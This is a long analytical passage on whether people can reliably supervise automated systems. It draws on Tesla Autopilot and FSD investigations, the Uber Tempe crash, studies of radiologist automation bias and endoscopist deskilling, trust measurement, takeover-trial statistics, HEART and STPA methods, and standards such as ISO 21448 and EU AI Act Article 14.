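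Martens and Zhang also note that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A driver can take the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into the next lane. Some takeovers cause crashes. In a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a family's house after its driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

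### Do drivers keep watching?

A car can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help. Level 2 drivers often have to notice the problem themselves, so their attention beforehand matters more than how quickly they respond to an alarm.

Reagan and colleagues lent partly automated cars to 20 volunteers for *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021). After a month, drivers of the car that both steered and controlled its speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Bainbridge's argument predicts this change, although only half of the volunteers had that car.

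*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman and colleagues, examines almost 19,000 Autopilot disengagements in 21 cars and concludes that drivers stayed vigilant enough to deal with the difficulties they met. However, the drivers had agreed to let researchers film them, which may have made them more careful.

Both results could be right. A car that needs correcting every few miles gives its driver both practice and a reason to keep watching. Researchers can observe thousands of those corrections in 21 cars, but they are unlikely to see even one of the rare failures that kill people, so they have to study crashes to learn about those.

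### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental self-driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account.

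An experimental autonomous vehicle's system detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the vehicle hit and killed her, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The operator was looking down towards her phone. KQED reports from the preliminary investigation that the system did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before impact, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled.

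The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second, and needed about 26 metres to stop under hard braking. An alert at the first detection would have given the operator roughly four seconds to start braking. By the time the system recognised the emergency, the car was only about 25 metres away, so even an operator who responded instantly could barely have stopped it in time.

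Uber's designers chose not to alert the operator when the vision software had trouble identifying an object, and the car could not detect that she was distracted. Cummings argues that these two design decisions led directly to the death, because nobody had treated either function as an important requirement. Her argument is stronger for detecting distraction, because operators might have learned to ignore alerts if they received one for every object the software had trouble identifying.

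According to the NTSB, the operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from the vigilance experiments, but a phone can make someone stop paying attention much sooner than fatigue does.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Elish's account fits this uneven outcome fairly well, though the operator still bears some responsibility, since watching the road was her job and she could have put the phone away.

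### Autopilot and supervised self-driving

The Tempe crash was a single case from a test programme, but Tesla's driver-assistance systems provide evidence from millions of privately owned cars. Autopilot steers and controls speed, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles turns and traffic lights in towns. Both are Level 2 systems.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

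| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A driver who is five seconds from an obstacle at 30 metres a second has just about enough room to spend three seconds taking over and then brake to a complete stop. More than half of these drivers had at least that long. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or began braking less than a second before the crash. NHTSA says drivers were meeting Tesla's requirements for attention when they crashed.

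The investigators blamed the design as well as the drivers. They called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system usable in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched off its automated steering if they persisted. Competing systems paused their steering and then resumed it, so the driver could stay physically involved, which is close to the continuous control that Bainbridge thought a supervisor needed. In another 55 crashes, drivers had apparently switched off the automated steering without realising it while cruise control stayed on, a clear risk of mode confusion.

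The 82 per cent figure shows that in many fatal or damaging failures, people had enough time to act but were not paying attention. It is not an estimate of *m*, and these figures cannot show how often supervision works, because a collection of crashes leaves out the drivers who looked up in time and braked.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stricter monitoring and larger warnings. It also introduced one-week suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The company said it disagreed with the regulator's analysis, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

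NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) soon questioned whether the recall had worked. The agency had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. Its testers found that, with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The option intended to reduce mode confusion was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Without the number of miles driven, the 20 crashes cannot show whether the crash rate changed, but the test results suggest that at least one part of the remedy was weak.

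Supervised self-driving is a harder problem, because the car may not detect when its cameras cannot get a clear view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system uses only cameras. In the crashes reviewed, it did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved to a more detailed investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026).

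A driver in these conditions may notice the sun in his eyes, but he has to guess how it affects the cameras.

According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the regulator is also examining 58 reports of traffic violations with the self-driving system on, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some of the cars had driven into junctions on a red light. Supervising such a car is difficult because the driver expects it to brake and has to judge when it has left this too late. At 15 metres a second, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared has to start 37.5 metres before the line, while the hardest practical braking can start at about 16 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in 1.4 seconds, so the driver has only that long to realise it isn't going to stop and press the pedal. A cautious driver can brake earlier, but then he has to brake for every red light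 himself.

Investigations of both systems continued into late 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. A system may have been on during a crash without causing it, and the redactions make the cause harder for outsiders to judge.

### Doctors who work with an aid

Like drivers, doctors who use a diagnostic aid risk loss of skill and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it against other evidence.

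*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of automation bias among specialists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
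| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to this bias, but it does not measure how many diagnoses the bias makes wrong in practice.

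In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before its introduction, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without the software. If doctors become this much less observant within months, they will miss adenomas that they would previously have found.

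The comparison does not prove that the software caused the decline, because the patients before and after were different people and no doctors were randomly assigned to work without it. The detection rate with the software on was 25.3 per cent, also below the original rate. If the software helps at all, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had also changed, although a large enough loss of skill could produce the same figures.

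Trials in breast screening show that AI support can improve care. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Results published in 2026 put the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that radiologists with AI missed dangerous cancers more often.

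In a German breast-screening programme, software checked radiologists' judgments, reversing the usual roles. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025), which covers about 460,000 women, reports that these prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The overall detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

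Radiologists in both programmes continued to read mammograms themselves, so they are closer to Bainbridge's operator in continuous control than to a driver who watches a car steer. But neither result shows how well they would read without the software after several years of using it, which is what the Polish study tried to find out.

### What each remedy demands of the machine

Most remedies for weak supervision appear to change only the person's task. In practice, they also require the machine to do something difficult.

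| Remedy | What the person has to do | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Keep watching the road | Recognise inattention, and slow down or stop if warnings fail |
| Longer warning | Return to the task before time runs out | Predict its own failure well ahead |
| Practice without the aid | Do the whole job regularly | Leave the job possible by hand |
| Remote assistance | Judge the scene from a distance | Recognise that it needs help, and wait safely |
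| Safe state without help | Nothing | Detect the problem and deal with it alone |

Driver monitoring is the most direct response to the Autopilot crashes, in which hazards were often visible for many seconds. But a driver can face the road without paying attention to it, and the San Antonio crash showed that the rule for restarting the count matters as much as the camera. If a driver ignores every warning, switching the system off would leave the car uncontrolled, so the car must be able to slow down and stop by itself.

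Longer warnings help only with problems that the system can predict. At 30 metres a second, a car must identify a problem 300 metres ahead to give a ten-second warning. It can do this for the end of a mapped motorway, but not for a load that falls off the lorry in front. People take over faster when the situation is urgent, so drivers given more time may use some of it to finish a message. They will still have longer to look around before they act, which could improve the takeover even if it doesn't make it faster.

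Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they can't be programmed with faults nobody has thought of. She warned against making the real machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Colonoscopists could maintain their skills by doing some examinations without the software. If the software does find more growths, doctors would be more likely to miss growths in the patients they examine without it.

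Remote assistance moves the person to a control centre. Waymo's staff, for example, respond to requests from a driverless car for help with a confusing scene while the car continues to drive itself. Because staff respond only to requests, they do not have to spend hours watching an empty road. But they cannot help if the car makes a mistake without sending a request. They also need time to understand a scene they have not been following, as Bainbridge's operators did at the start of a shift, so the car has to be able to wait somewhere safe.

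If a system can reach a safe state on its own, nobody has to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. By that standard, a car that relies on its driver to notice a stationary vehicle on a motorway needs a better safeguard.

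Roboticists have begun to take a similar position. Pagliarani and colleagues write that a robot that requires continuous monitoring is not trustworthy, even if it is otherwise safe and capable. In their scheme, the robot predicts a cautious lower limit for the safety margin of each possible action. If the allowed chance of error is 1 per cent, the real margin should fall below that limit in at most 1 per cent of test runs. The robot takes an action only if its limit is above zero, and otherwise switches to a simple, recognisable fallback. The scheme depends on accurate predictions, so designers still have to test it in conditions outside the robot's training data.

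A slow machine is easy to stop. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" lets owners move a car around a car park by phone while they watch it. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 after finding mainly low-speed collisions with minor damage and no reported injuries, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Owners evidently failed to prevent some collisions, but the low speed limited the harm. By contrast, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash.

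Some companies have already removed the person who would take over. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit is not a finding of fault. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* contrasts Tesla's self-certification with the formal exemption that Zoox, another robotaxi company, obtained.

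Automated systems still make errors when no person supervises them. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) describes a review that NHTSA opened in November 2026 of 2,895 driverless Waymo vehicles, after reports that they were still passing stopped school buses despite a software update meant to fix this. A car that fails to detect that it should stop for a bus will not switch to a fallback or request help. An attentive driver might have stopped it. However, Waymo can correct every car with one successful update, which is not possible with human drivers.

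### Field data that would decide between the views

To settle the dispute, researchers need to know how often a system makes dangerous errors and what share of them its supervisor corrects. As errors become rarer and drivers get used to the system, that share should stay high if supervision works and fall if Bainbridge is right. If it falls, the system and its supervisor together become less safe only if the supervisor's performance declines faster than the system improves.

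Crash reports alone cannot supply these figures. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and NHTSA found that airbags fire in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that gaps in federal data prevent the public from judging Tesla's claim that supervised self-driving is far safer than human driving. Even a complete count of crashes would leave out the errors that drivers corrected.

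Manufacturers could log every takeover and what the driver was looking at, then simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. That would separate necessary takeovers from those in which the driver was impatient. Takeovers are far more common than fatal crashes, so a large fleet would soon produce enough of them to compare drivers in their first week with drivers in their second year. The simulations would have to be accurate enough to reveal errors that the car's own software missed.

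In its inquiry into the Autopilot recall, NHTSA asked Tesla to report the weekly miles driven with Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the fix. By January 2026, Tesla had installed the fix in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so only about 1% remained without it for comparison. A manufacturer unsure whether a new monitoring rule works could send it to a randomly chosen half of its cars a few weeks early and compare crashes and necessary takeovers between the two halves.

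Hospitals could measure loss of skill by switching off the aid for a small, random share of examinations over several years, with a second doctor to protect the patients. If detection without the aid fell steadily among doctors who used it, but not among similar doctors who did not, the Polish result would be much harder to explain as a change in patients. The harm would then depend on how often doctors have to work without the aid, for instance during a computer failure or after moving to a hospital without one.

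## Whether studies of users can count as evidence of safety

Before a car goes on sale, its manufacturer has no field data on how well drivers will supervise it, but the safety case must still include a claim about their supervision. For a car like the one in San Antonio, the claim might be that drivers will brake in time for at least 95 per cent of the stationary vehicles that the system misses. A safety engineer will ask what evidence supports that figure. Human factors researchers can offer questionnaires, simulator results and design principles, but many engineers doubt that these are evidence of safety at all.

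### What engineers expect of evidence

According to the 2025 National Academies report, the usual metrics for a software component include failure rates, availability, test coverage and traceability. Traceability means that an inspector can follow each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. A finding that drivers liked a display does not obviously fit among these requirements, design parts and tests.

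The National Academies committee adds that many approaches to safety-critical systems call for compliance to be "assured without human intervention" and demonstrated before deployment. The common practice of letting a learned system advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient, does not fit that standard. But the committee's report also lists "predictable human interaction" among the things a safe design may rely on. The dispute is therefore mostly about how predictable people are, which researchers can study.

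Aviation's version of the one-in-a-billion standard applies to catastrophic failures per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance on meeting it, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, held that calculating the probability of crew errors was not feasible. Manufacturers could still count on a correct crew response in their safety assessments if an evaluation showed that pilots could manage it in time without exceptional skill or strength. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to the equipment, while evidence about people is used to judge whether the crew's task is reasonable.

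That compromise suits trained pilots and equipment whose failures engineers can list. It fits ordinary drivers and learned camera software less well.

### How well the measures predict conduct

Researchers measure people's dealings with a system in four main ways.

| Measure | What it records | Link to conduct | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | The person's stated attitude | Weak on average | People rely on things they distrust |
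| Reliance in a test | Answers accepted, takeovers made | Direct, under the conditions tested | Ordinary use may differ from the test |
| Eye tracking | Where the person looks | Direct for monitoring | A person can look without noticing |
| Test of the mental model | What the person expects the system to do | Plausible, but seldom measured | Knowledge may not lead to timely action |

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to study users. Psychologists judge them partly by their reliability (whether they give consistent results) and validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. For a safety case, the important kind of validity is whether people with higher scores behave differently.

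Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research on whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more, and found that the average correlation was quite low. ("Dependence" is their word for reliance.) In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. An engineer who used trust ratings to estimate a change in behaviour would probably overestimate it.

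Trust ratings can also miss a change completely. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 online volunteers whether patterns of squares contained more blue or more orange. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and the volunteers could then change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half the volunteers and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

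The volunteers rated their trust 31 times, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. But they switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The effect was small, and neither group's trend was statistically significant on its own. Still, a manufacturer that only surveyed these people about trust would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Other people rely heavily on systems they say they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI answers contained invented facts and shallow reasoning, but they used AI a great deal because social barriers kept them from asking human experts. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that as a task gets harder, people may also rely more on an aid because they need the help, even as its more frequent errors lower their trust. Wickens and Dixon compared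 this reliance to clinging to a concrete life preserver.

Older evidence from a closer setting supports the other side. In the simulated process plant described in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators watched a controller less when they trusted it more, and took over by hand from controllers they distrusted. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could predict how operators would divide the work. More recently, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues found that a three-item scale predicted people's intention to rely on an AI system. But intentions are self-reported and may not match what people do.

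The wording of the question may explain some of the conflict. Earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on an AI system. Muir and Moray's operators were rating the particular machines they were running. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where people made a decision before and after talking to a chatbot, only trust in its competence predicted reliance. Even that link was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.209, compared with 0.479 for the view people held beforehand. A manufacturer that uses a questionnaire should probably ask how well the system does a specific job.

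Eye tracking shows a similar pattern. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that operators looked at an automated system less often when they rated its performance highly. Their trust in its process or purpose was not linked to how often they looked. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes how often and how long people look at the automation as the main eye-tracking measures, and reports inconsistent results for more elaborate measures based on patterns of eye movement.

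A driving experiment shows that gaze is more useful in a safety case as a record of supervision than as a sign of trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car and asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted it. In heavy rain, with the car drifting slightly and money supposedly at stake, drivers trusted the car less, watched the road more and took manual control more often.

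Drivers' reported trust and their monitoring of the car diverged after a failure. On a later drive, the car swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell immediately and recovered gradually, while monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. For a while, drivers reported less trust than before the failure but had already stopped monitoring the car more closely than usual. Trust scores alone would therefore have overstated how cautious the drivers were.

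Tests of the mental model are the least developed of the four. The 2022 National Academies report lists several methods, including interviews, thinking aloud and prediction tasks, in which people say what the system will do in a given situation. A prediction task would be simple to run for the San Antonio car. Researchers could show owners a scene in which their car approaches a stationary car at 75 miles an hour, and ask whether cruise control would slow their car down. Each answer would be right or wrong, so engineers could write a requirement that a stated share of owners answer correctly.

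A driver could make a correct prediction and still not look up in time, just as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots understood the modes but failed to use that knowledge. The 2022 committee also warned that researchers were producing more and more measures of trust, mental models and explanation quality but had not yet established which were reliable and valid. It wanted them to agree on a common set so that they could compare results.

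Direct tests of reliance are the best evidence for a claim about how users behave, but they require many participants. Other measures can help explain a bad result.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose 60 drivers each face one takeover in a simulator, and all 60 succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

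(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 60 drivers, the bound is 3/60, so a perfect result supports only the claim that drivers fail less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 30 |
| Below 5 per cent | 60 |
| Below 1 per cent | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
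| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The last row corresponds to the error rate that the 2025 National Academies report gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. At ten minutes per trial, the trials in that row would take one simulator about 57,000 years. A single failure raises the bound for 60 drivers from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Researchers often save money by testing fewer people several times, such as six drivers with ten takeovers each. If each driver either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information, and six successful drivers support only the claim that fewer than 39 per cent of drivers would fail. People also get quicker with practice, so usually only the first takeover resembles a real emergency.

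However, a driver does not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard alone. If a car needs its driver to intervene once in a million hours, and the driver fails to do so less than 5 per cent of the time, the two together fail less than once in 20 million hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours with the same driver, the car could need intervention no more than once in 50 million hours. The simulator study supports the claim that the driver reduces the failure rate by a factor of 20, and engineers have to achieve the rest of the reduction by improving the car.

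Engineers already accept such modest claims in some industries. In chemical plants, they commonly assume that a trained operator with enough time and a clear procedure will fail to respond to an alarm about one time in ten. Thirty trials without a failure would support a figure of that size.

A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to people and conditions like those in the trials. The San Antonio driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in his car and was looking for a charging station. Three thousand successful takeovers by volunteers who knew that researchers were watching would be weak evidence of how someone in his position would respond.

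### Building an error probability from the task

The nuclear industry has had this shortage of trials since the 1970s, because nobody can watch operators handle thousands of reactor accidents. Its answer is *human reliability analysis*, which estimates the probability of an error from the type of task and the conditions in which people do it. One well-known method is HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986. An analyst looks up a basic error probability *G* for the type of task, then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

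*P* = *G* × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

*M* is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error probability, according to Williams's table. *A* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies.

For a driver who has to take the wheel after a warning chime, the calculation might go like this:

1. The analyst classes the takeover as a routine, well-practised, rapid task that takes little skill, for which *G* is 0.02.
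2. Time is short. The table gives *M* = 11, and she sets *A* at 0.2, so the factor is 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.
3. The driver's idea of the system differs from the designer's. The table gives *M* = 8, and she again sets *A* at 0.2, so the factor is 7 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.4.
4. The result is 0.02 × 3 × 2.4 = 0.144, or about one failure in seven.

The answer depends heavily on her judgement. Setting both values of *A* at 0.1 would have given about 7 per cent, and setting them at 0.4 would have given 38 per cent. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar methods against known error rates, and found that about 72 per cent of the assessors' estimates were within a factor of ten. For an estimate of 14 per cent, that range runs from 1.4 per cent to certain failure.

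HEART's table also fits supervisory work badly. It multiplies the error probability by only 1.1 for the first half hour of prolonged inactivity and by 1.05 for each hour after that. If Bainbridge's argument is right, the multiplier should be much larger for a driver who has had nothing to do.

The method is better for comparing designs than for producing a number to put in a safety case. In the example, giving the driver ample time would cut the estimate by two-thirds, which suggests that an earlier warning would help more than extra instructions in the manual. User studies could improve the table by running the same takeover with and without a long quiet period beforehand, then replacing the 1.1 with a value measured for drivers.

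### The person as a controller

Some safety engineers think that estimating a human error probability is a mistake, because it treats the person as a part that breaks at random. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats both people and software as controllers. Each controller acts according to a model of the thing it controls and updates that model from feedback. On this view, accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

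Applied to the San Antonio car, the analysis would run roughly as follows:

1. *Name the hazard.* The car approaches a stationary vehicle too fast to stop.
2. *Draw the control loops.* The driver controls the car through the pedals and wheel, and gets feedback from the road, the display and the alerts. The gaze monitor watches the driver.
3. *List the unsafe actions.* The driver might fail to brake, brake when there is no need, brake too late, or release the brake too soon.
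4. *Look for causes.* He might fail to brake because he is looking at the screen and short glances keep restarting the monitor's count, or because he sees the Honda and expects the car to stop.
5. *Write requirements.* For example, the monitor must not restart its count until the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

The two-second figure is invented, and only a study of drivers could show whether it gives them long enough to notice a stopped car. Such a study has a place in the chain of traceability because it tests whether a requirement achieves its purpose. An engineer can also act on the result without knowing how often drivers look away.

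The analysis does not show how likely each cause is, and it can miss causes that nobody thought of. An engineer who used it would still need trials or field data to decide which problems to fix first.

Some specialists in autonomous systems support testing requirements. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on a seminar held at Schloss Dagstuhl in April 2024. The participants called a safety metric for a machine-learning component a contradiction in terms, because safety belongs to the whole system. They wanted to attach metrics to requirements instead of components. A driver study has an advantage here over a test of the camera software alone, since it measures the car and the driver together.

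### Checking the claims in use

A safety case written before launch depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check until later. The 2025 National Academies report makes this point about detectors of unfamiliar objects, whose estimated error rates are valid only if the unfamiliar objects in the tests resemble those on the road. User studies have the same weakness, because researchers can stage only the failures they know about.

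Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a way to keep a safety case up to date. Engineers treat its claims as initial estimates and revise them as data arrives from the deployed vehicles. They choose measurable indicators for individual claims, so that they can tell from a bad result which part of the argument has failed.

A simple rule for revising the expected failure rate, which assumes no prior knowledge, estimates it as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). After 60 perfect simulator trials, the estimate is 1/62, or 1.6 per cent. Suppose that the first owners then face 500 situations in which they need to take over, and fail in 40. The estimate becomes 41/562, or 7.3 per cent, and a claim that the rate is below 5 per cent no longer looks tenable. The manufacturer could respond by tightening the gaze monitor or restricting the roads on which the system works. Revising the estimate in this way requires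 the cars to record the takeovers that drivers needed to make and didn't.

Crash-free miles are a poorer indicator. The Dagstuhl participants had seen companies drive some distance with a safety driver, then drive further without one and extrapolate from the result. A single crash upsets the statistics, and the company may argue that it was a freak event or that the next software build has fixed the cause. But if the company has changed the software, the earlier miles were driven with a different system from the one being assessed.

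### What retraining does to earlier studies

Retraining raises the same problem for user studies, and it can make a study's result wrong even if people behave as before. Suppose a diagnostic aid gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 cases, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Doctors accept 10 per cent of the obvious mistakes and 90 per cent of the subtle ones. The manufacturer then retrains the aid, which removes 70 of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones.

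| Per 1,000 cases | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes accepted | 8 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Subtle mistakes accepted | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All mistakes accepted | 26 of 100 | 19 of 30 |
| Over-reliance rate | 26% | 63% |

Patients are better off, because doctors now accept 19 wrong answers instead of 26. But engineers who used the old acceptance rate of 26 per cent in a safety case would predict that doctors accept about eight. If the researchers had reported acceptance rates separately for obvious and subtle mistakes, engineers could have recalculated the total from the new mix of errors without another study. They would still need to check that the doctors had not become less careful with a better aid.

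Some findings are more likely than others to still hold after a system is retrained. Retraining a car's camera software does not change whether drivers notice a chime, provided that the chime sounds as often and for the same reasons. A study of whether drivers recognise when the car is about to miss something has to be repeated, because the retrained software will miss different things.

The 2022 National Academies committee wanted user testing before every software update, particularly if the update changes what is displayed or how the system behaves. Repeating 3,000 trials for each monthly update is not feasible, so manufacturers need a rule for when a smaller test is enough. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* finds little or no consensus on how to test systems that people supervise. Until there is a consensus, a user study in a safety case should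 at least name the software version that people used.

### What standards and laws ask for

Existing rules give evidence about people a place, but they rarely say how good it has to be.

| Rule | What it asks about people | Required level of human performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Consider foreseeable misuse of a road vehicle's functions | None stated |
| UL 4600 | Support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning | None stated |
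| European aviation guidance on AI | Design for the crew's understanding, errors and share of the task | None stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | None stated |

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, as well as hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough, even though nothing has broken. Engineers look for situations that could trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from those they know about, and search for others. A study that shows how drivers misuse a gaze monitor is therefore clearly relevant. But Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the standard is ambiguous about machine learning and gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

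UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a full safety case but does not prescribe a particular test, so a manufacturer can use a user study if it can explain why the study supports the claim. The standard mainly covers vehicles that drive without a human supervisor, and the people it considers are mostly passengers, other road users and maintenance staff. It is therefore less useful for a Level 2 car, where the claim about the driver matters most.

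A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives guidance on machine learning. It distinguishes systems that assist a person from systems that work with a person as a team, and sets more human factors objectives for the second kind. These objectives cover explanations that suit the operator, the handling of errors, and communication between the person and the system. A manufacturer would have to use analysis and evaluations with users to show that it had met them. This is close to aviation's older practice of judging whether a task is reasonable.

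Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal demand for human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 affects cars and aircraft only to the extent that their own EU rules take account of it.

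The 2025 National Academies report notes that the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in a system's development, while the road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. Early involvement lets a regulator question an assumption about operators while the design can still change. The committee wants manufacturers in general to show that a system is safe enough before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents.

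### Can a law require abilities that people lack?

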